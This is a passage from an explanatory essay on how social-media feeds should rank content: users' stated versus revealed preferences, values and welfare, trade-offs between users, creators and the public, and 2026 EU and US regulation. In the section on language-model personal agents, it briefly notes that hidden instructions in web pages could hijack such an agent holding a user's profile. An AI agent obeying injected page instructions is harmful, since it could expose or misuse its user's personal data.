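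Feeds can also help people discover what they want. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify began recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. He wants users to have more control over their feeds, but accepts that House might not have realised this if she had specified in advance everything she wanted to see. To reduce that risk, a system could tell users that they often engage with content popular in a particular group and ask whether they want more of it.

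Brown goes further and argues that feeds frustrate second-order desires "by design", because behaviour is such poor evidence of them. That does not quite follow, because a system that cannot detect whether people endorse their viewing will still suit the nurse. How much feeds frustrate second-order desires therefore depends on how many users are like her and how many are like the man.

### Values and welfare instead of preferences

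All these rules still rank options by some version of what a person prefers. Edelman and colleagues object that ranking chatbot answers leaves out people's reasons, and the same objection applies to all these rules. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Edelman and colleagues propose representing values explicitly, which would let people inspect and dispute those values.

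Philips similarly argues that there must be something good for people to aim at when they form preferences. We discount preferences based on false beliefs or weak imagination because we expect them not to reflect that good. He thinks a person's good is a favourable fit between their nature and the world, and that we would rationally prefer a life with this fit because it is good for us. On this view, the man could be wrong about what suits him even after careful thought. Edelman and colleagues are less willing to overrule people, and want systems to learn what people themselves care about.

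Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method for identifying the values people consider wisest. A chatbot asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants who began by citing the Bible ended up caring that the girl had trusted mentors to consult. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. This shows that people can accept such a method, but not that a feed built on it would improve their lives.

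Edelman and colleagues say they restrict only the form a value can take, much as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what people say. This is their reply to the worry that somebody will decide that poetry is a value and stock car racing is not. They require a value to matter for its own sake, so becoming wealthy would not normally qualify, but having fun with friends could.

The restriction still leaves out much of the information a feed needs. Edelman and colleagues distinguish values from tastes, and the fact that the man values laughter does not show which comedian he finds funny. His values might set the purpose of his feed, but the system would still need his behaviour or ratings to choose the clips.

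Values conflict, as preferences do. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a more comprehensive value that explains when each of the others matters. Respect for a listener, for example, can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Philips doubts that people can work out the right balance in advance, because how much they want of one good thing depends on how much they already have of the others. He thinks people mostly find it by living and adjusting.

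### What each standard would mean at half past twelve

Applied to the man with the videos, the standards lead to different recommendations and require very different data.

| What counts | What the system would do at 00:30 | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Play the clip he is most likely to finish | His viewing record |
| Reflective preference | Suggest stopping, if he would conclude that twenty minutes was enough | His opinion after reviewing a week of his sleep and viewing, or a prediction of it |
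| Choices in sound conditions | Suggest bed if midnight choices are unsound; if all his choices count, only rank the comedy episode above the clips | The same choices at different hours, and a decision about which conditions are unsound |
| Endorsed preferences | Continue if he is happy to enjoy the clips; otherwise offer to stop | Whether he wants to keep this taste, and whether he understands how the feed has shaped it |
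| His values | Offer one last comedy sketch and then end, if he cares about both laughter and rest | An interview about what he wants from his evenings |
| His welfare | Suggest bed, if losing sleep harms him more than the clips help | His sleep, mood and work over several weeks, and a theory of what is good for him |

The behavioural standard is appealing partly because platforms already have the data for it. A system that used only that data would give the nurse the same recommendation as the man. Under the other standards, it would mostly have no reason to interfere with her late nights, provided that they do her no harm.

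The platform would also have to decide when to ask the man. The clips would influence his answer at half past twelve, and tiredness would influence it at breakfast. Asking at several times would show whether his answers agree. If they conflict and he has never tried to stop, more questions may not reveal a settled preference. The platform could then at least switch off autoplay, so that he would have to choose each new clip.

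## Whose preferences should count, and who should decide

Even if a user and a platform agreed on what the user wants to watch at a given moment, the user's feed would still affect other people. Each video it shows takes a place that another creator's video could have had, and some videos are about people who never agreed to appear in them.

### Who can lose from a ranking

Users can lose time and sleep, or miss posts they would have been glad to see. Creators can lose their audience and therefore their income. Advertisers pay to reach people, so they lose when a ranking shortens visits or puts their adverts next to posts that repel customers.

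People discussed in posts may have the most at stake and the least influence over how those posts are ranked. If a video falsely accuses a baker of poisoning her customers, a ranking that spreads it can ruin her, even if she has no account. The public also loses if voters become more hostile or worse informed. Lazar and colleagues point out that feeds give people almost no way to express such concerns through behaviour. A user may want public debate to serve democracy, but she can't show this by clicking on a post.

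These interests also depend on one another. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), by three researchers at Google, describes a hypothetical system that knows exactly how much each user would enjoy each item. Giving every user their favourite item would ignore what creators need in order to continue, so it may not be the best the system could do.

Suppose a woman who makes beekeeping videos needs 1,000 regular viewers to carry on. For 900 people, her channel is worth 10 points and the next best is worth 4. For another 100, her channel is worth 7 and a gardening channel is worth 8. If everyone gets their favourite, she has 900 viewers and gives up, and her fans lose 5,400 points in total. Sending the other 100 people to her would keep the channel going, but they would lose 100 points in total by getting slightly worse recommendations for the benefit of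 strangers. Boutilier and colleagues say that few large platforms, if any, make trade-offs between users on this scale.

### Adding up the interests of different groups

Platforms' ranking scores already give some weight to interests beyond the user's next click. In a simplified formula that Brown quotes, a predicted like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, while low-quality news counts −7. A post certain to be low-quality news therefore loses as much as it would gain from a 70% chance of a share.

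The usual technical answer extends this sum to whole groups:

value(ranking) = Σ₉ w(g) × b(g, ranking)

Here b(g, ranking) is the benefit of the ranking to group *g*, and w(g) is the weight of the group's interests. In the invented example below, ranking A favours engagement and ranking B moves hostile posts down. Benefits run from 0 to 10.

| | Users | Creators | Public | Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | Total with weights of 50%, 20% and 30% |
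|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Ranking B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from users to the public reverses the choice. With the creators' weight fixed at 20%, the choice reverses once the public's weight passes about 26%.

A change of units can have the same effect. If an analyst had measured the benefit to the public from 0 to 20, the scores for it would be 4 and 14, and B would come first by 7.4 to 6.8, even with the original weights. A weight therefore means little until someone decides how a point for one group compares with a point for another.

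One way to avoid weights is to choose the ranking whose worst-off group does best. That favours B, since its lowest score is 5 and A's is 2. But this rule ignores how much everybody else loses, and it still needs comparable scores to identify the worst-off group.

### Why data cannot supply the weights

Better experiments would improve the estimates in the table, but they would not show whether the public should get 20% or 30% of the weight. A company could ask people, but it would first have to decide whether to ask its users, its creators or the whole country, and how to combine their answers. It could also work out which weights its past decisions imply, but those weights might be wrong.

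Comparing gains between people is difficult even within one group. Suppose a new ranking raises one user's satisfaction from 6 to 7 out of 10 and lowers another's from 8 to 7. The average stays the same, but the first user may gain more than the second loses if the first rarely gives high scores and the second gives an 8 to anything tolerable. Behaviour doesn't resolve this, because a person who consistently chooses one option may prefer it only slightly. Money provides a common unit, but a rich person may pay $20 to avoid a small annoyance when a poor person couldn't afford to pay it to avoid a serious one.

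In extreme cases, people confidently compare one person's loss with another's. Few would doubt that a girl with an eating disorder loses more from a stream of weight-loss videos than another user loses by waiting a little longer for one. That confidence comes partly from a view about what matters in life, which behavioural logs don't contain.

Adding up gains and losses also lets enough small gains outweigh any large loss. If a million people slightly enjoy the video about the baker, their total enjoyment may exceed what she loses. Boutilier and colleagues object that maximising users' total benefit leaves out fairness. That total would also leave out the baker.

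### Leaving the decision to the company

Companies know their services best and can test a change on millions of people before adopting it. They also claim the same freedom as editors to choose what to show. *Google, Meta, TikTok sue to block California youth social media law* (2026) quotes Meta's complaint that the state may not override the company's "editorial judgments about how to curate and display" posts. Boston 25 News' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* reports that TikTok compares its feed to the selections that bookshops and television networks make.

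These arguments concern what a government may forbid, and a company could have every right to choose its objective and still choose badly. Leaving a platform is also harder than leaving a bookshop, because someone who leaves Instagram leaves her friends behind. The baker was never a customer, so he can't avoid the effects by switching.

When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, the company decided by itself what counted as a meaningful interaction for everyone who used the site. Lazar and colleagues worry that when a few owners control so much attention, they can intervene arbitrarily in public debate.

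### Letting each user choose

If people could choose their own ranking service, nobody would need to set one objective for everyone. Under a proposal called middleware, independent companies would rank a platform's posts for users who chose their service. Bluesky's custom feeds are a working example, but Lazar and colleagues report that the idea has otherwise largely stalled. Ranking services have needed behavioural data, and platforms refuse to share it, citing competition and data protection law.

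Lazar and colleagues think that personal agents built on language models could get round this, because a language model can judge a post by reading it. Such an agent might work as follows:

1. The user tells it what she wants, and it keeps a description in ordinary language that she can read and correct.
2. It searches blogs, news sites and several social networks for candidates, including her friends' posts.
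3. It compares the candidates with her description and with a record of what it has recently shown her, so that the feed does not become repetitive.
4. She can ask why it picked something and change the instructions.

People could then follow friends on several networks without opening any of them, which would make it easier to leave a platform. Lazar and colleagues answer many objections, with varying success. They expect computing costs to fall, but admit there is no easy way to spare users the effort of instructing an agent. Hidden instructions in a web page could hijack an agent that holds a detailed profile of its user. They call this threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation. They also accept that agents run by technology companies could give those companies even finer control over people's lives.

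Better engineering might solve those problems, but a perfectly loyal agent would still serve only one person. If its user enjoys the video about the baker, the agent has no reason to leave it out. Lazar and colleagues suggest building in limits for collective risks, and someone other than the user would have to set those limits.

### Deciding through public institutions

Elections give a say to people who do not use a platform but are affected by its rankings, and a law can bind every company at once. For example, California's Assembly Bill 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bars platforms from giving personalised feeds of users' posts to anyone under 16.

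A government with power over rankings could use it to bury criticism. A rule about which personal data a feed may use carries less of this risk than a rule about which opinions should come first, but it can still restrict speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the Californian law "a massive privacy and free speech nightmare". Lecher (2026) reports in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* that the group and others argued the law was so broad that it would amount to a full ban on social media for teenagers.

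A citizens' panel might reduce the risk of partisan control. Organisers would draw members of the public by lot, let them hear evidence and ask them to recommend an objective. Klingefjord and colleagues' work on values for ChatGPT came close to this, and most of their representative sample of Americans accepted the result as fair. But a panel's members aren't accountable to voters, so a legislature or a company would still have to decide whether to follow the panel's recommendation.

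### Relying on experts

An experiment by Burton and colleagues showed that users can fail to notice when a feed misleads them. Doctors can recognise dangerous material about eating disorders, and journalists can check whether a story is true.

Experts can know a ranking's effects without knowing how to trade them off. A sleep researcher can estimate how ninety minutes of late viewing affects the man with the videos, but has no special authority on how much tiredness a good laugh is worth. One ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge added news from reliable sources, which reduced polarisation but worsened users' reported experience. Experts are better placed to supply one part of a ranking, such as a warning that a treatment is dangerous, than to set all of its weights.

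### Two cases that divide the answers

A student who wants to leave a platform only if her classmates leave too is in a collective trap, and more individual choice does not free her. If she left, an agent could show her their posts, but they would not see hers unless she kept posting. Experts could discover the trap with a survey, but they could not make everyone leave together. Parents can agree to take their children off the platform at the same time. A law can require this without their agreement, but it also binds families who were content.

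Companies may face a similar problem, because a teenager who reaches a limit on one app can open another. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by US states that its platforms had harmed young users. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that Meta puts the total payment at about $18 billion, and that part of it depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting specified measures and making matching payments. Neither had joined by early November.

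On average, the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation but worsened users' reported experience, and the effect on experience was about 1.4 times as large in standard deviations. Someone who gave a standard deviation of each measure equal weight would therefore reject the rankings. They would accept them only if they gave polarisation more than about 1.4 times as much weight as experience. Using standard deviations does not make the two measures equally important, because it only compares each change with how much people differ on that measure.

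A company or a user who considered only users' experience would keep the old ranking. A legislature could count the benefit to everyone else, but its members have a personal interest in how voters feel about the other party. Political scientists can study whether lower polarisation strengthens democracy, which some of them doubt. If it does not, the case for making users' experience worse is much weaker.

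### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act relies partly on users making informed choices. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommendation systems, including which criteria matter most and why, and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each system that does not use profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Both articles are in force, and both give weight to the stated preferences that users express by picking an option.

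Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, quotes an EU official as saying that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the feed without personalisation. The other 99.8% may prefer the personalised feed, or they may have left the default alone, as many Instagram users did with like counts. The figure also does not measure demand for a personalised feed with a different objective, because Article 38 does not require platforms to offer one.

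In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, turned to other duties in the Act, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks. In February it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It reached a similar view of Meta's Facebook and Instagram in July. In September a Commission spokesperson said that neither company had offered enough to close its case (Eunews, 2026).

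On 6 November the Commission went further and criticised how TikTok's "For You" feed ranks videos. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports officials saying that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based system. The Commission's preliminary view is that users who watch videos about sadness or body image get more of them, and that pressing "not interested" does too little because viewing time counts for more. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

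The Commission's aim is to protect users' welfare, but much of its remedy relies on their stated preferences. When a girl asks for fewer weight-loss videos and the feed keeps sending them, following her request would also serve her welfare. But if she sincerely asks for more, following her request could harm her. The more varied recommendations the Commission also wants could protect her in that case, though only by overriding what she said. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would also learn less about the many people who watch without ever pressing a button.

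TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. According to Világgazdaság, this is the fifth time the Commission has accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, and none of the accusations had led to a fine at the time of its report.

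### New York and California

New York's SAFE for Kids Act covers everyone under 18. Its final rules, which the state's attorney general released on 28 July 2026, apply to platforms where users spend at least 20% of their time on "addictive feeds", meaning feeds of user-generated posts that rely on personal data or past behaviour. These platforms need a parent's consent to show a minor such a feed. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* explains that the minor must first agree to let the platform ask the parent. If either refuses, the minor can still use the service without the personalised feed.

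New York's law exempts search results and posts from accounts that a minor follows. It therefore accepts following and searching as signs of what a young person wants, but accepts watching only if a parent agrees. One of the law's sponsors, quoted in the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Governor Hochul Release Final SAFE for Kids Act*, said that algorithms "force-feed" children content they don't want. The audit of Twitter gives little support to such a broad claim, since users wanted most of what the engagement feed showed them, but those users were adults. The exemption for followed accounts is less neutral than it looks, because the algorithmic feed in the experiment on X changed whom people followed.

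California's law is stricter about feeds but covers only under-16s. They may keep their accounts if the platform withholds personalised feeds, autoplay and other features the law calls addictive. Google, Meta and TikTok sued separately on 4 November, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and replaces parents' judgement with the state's.

| Rule | Status at the latest report | What it treats as a guide to the feed |
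|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 27 and 38 | In force | The user's informed choice between options |
| EU action on "For You" | Preliminary finding, 6 November 2026 | Explicit requests, with limits where content may harm |
| New York | Takes effect 25 January 2027; enforcement only after 24 July 2027 | Following and searching; behaviour only with a parent's consent |
| California | Due to start 1 January 2027; no court ruling by 6 November 2026 | The state's view of children's welfare, ahead of their behaviour |

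The American laws would also affect the student's class differently. In New York, each parent who consents puts one more classmate back on the personalised feed, and the remaining parents may feel pressure to consent too. California's rule would prevent that by removing the feed from all under-16s at once. But her classmates could still be on the platform, which would give her a reason to stay, so the rule would help her only if she wanted to escape the feed itself.
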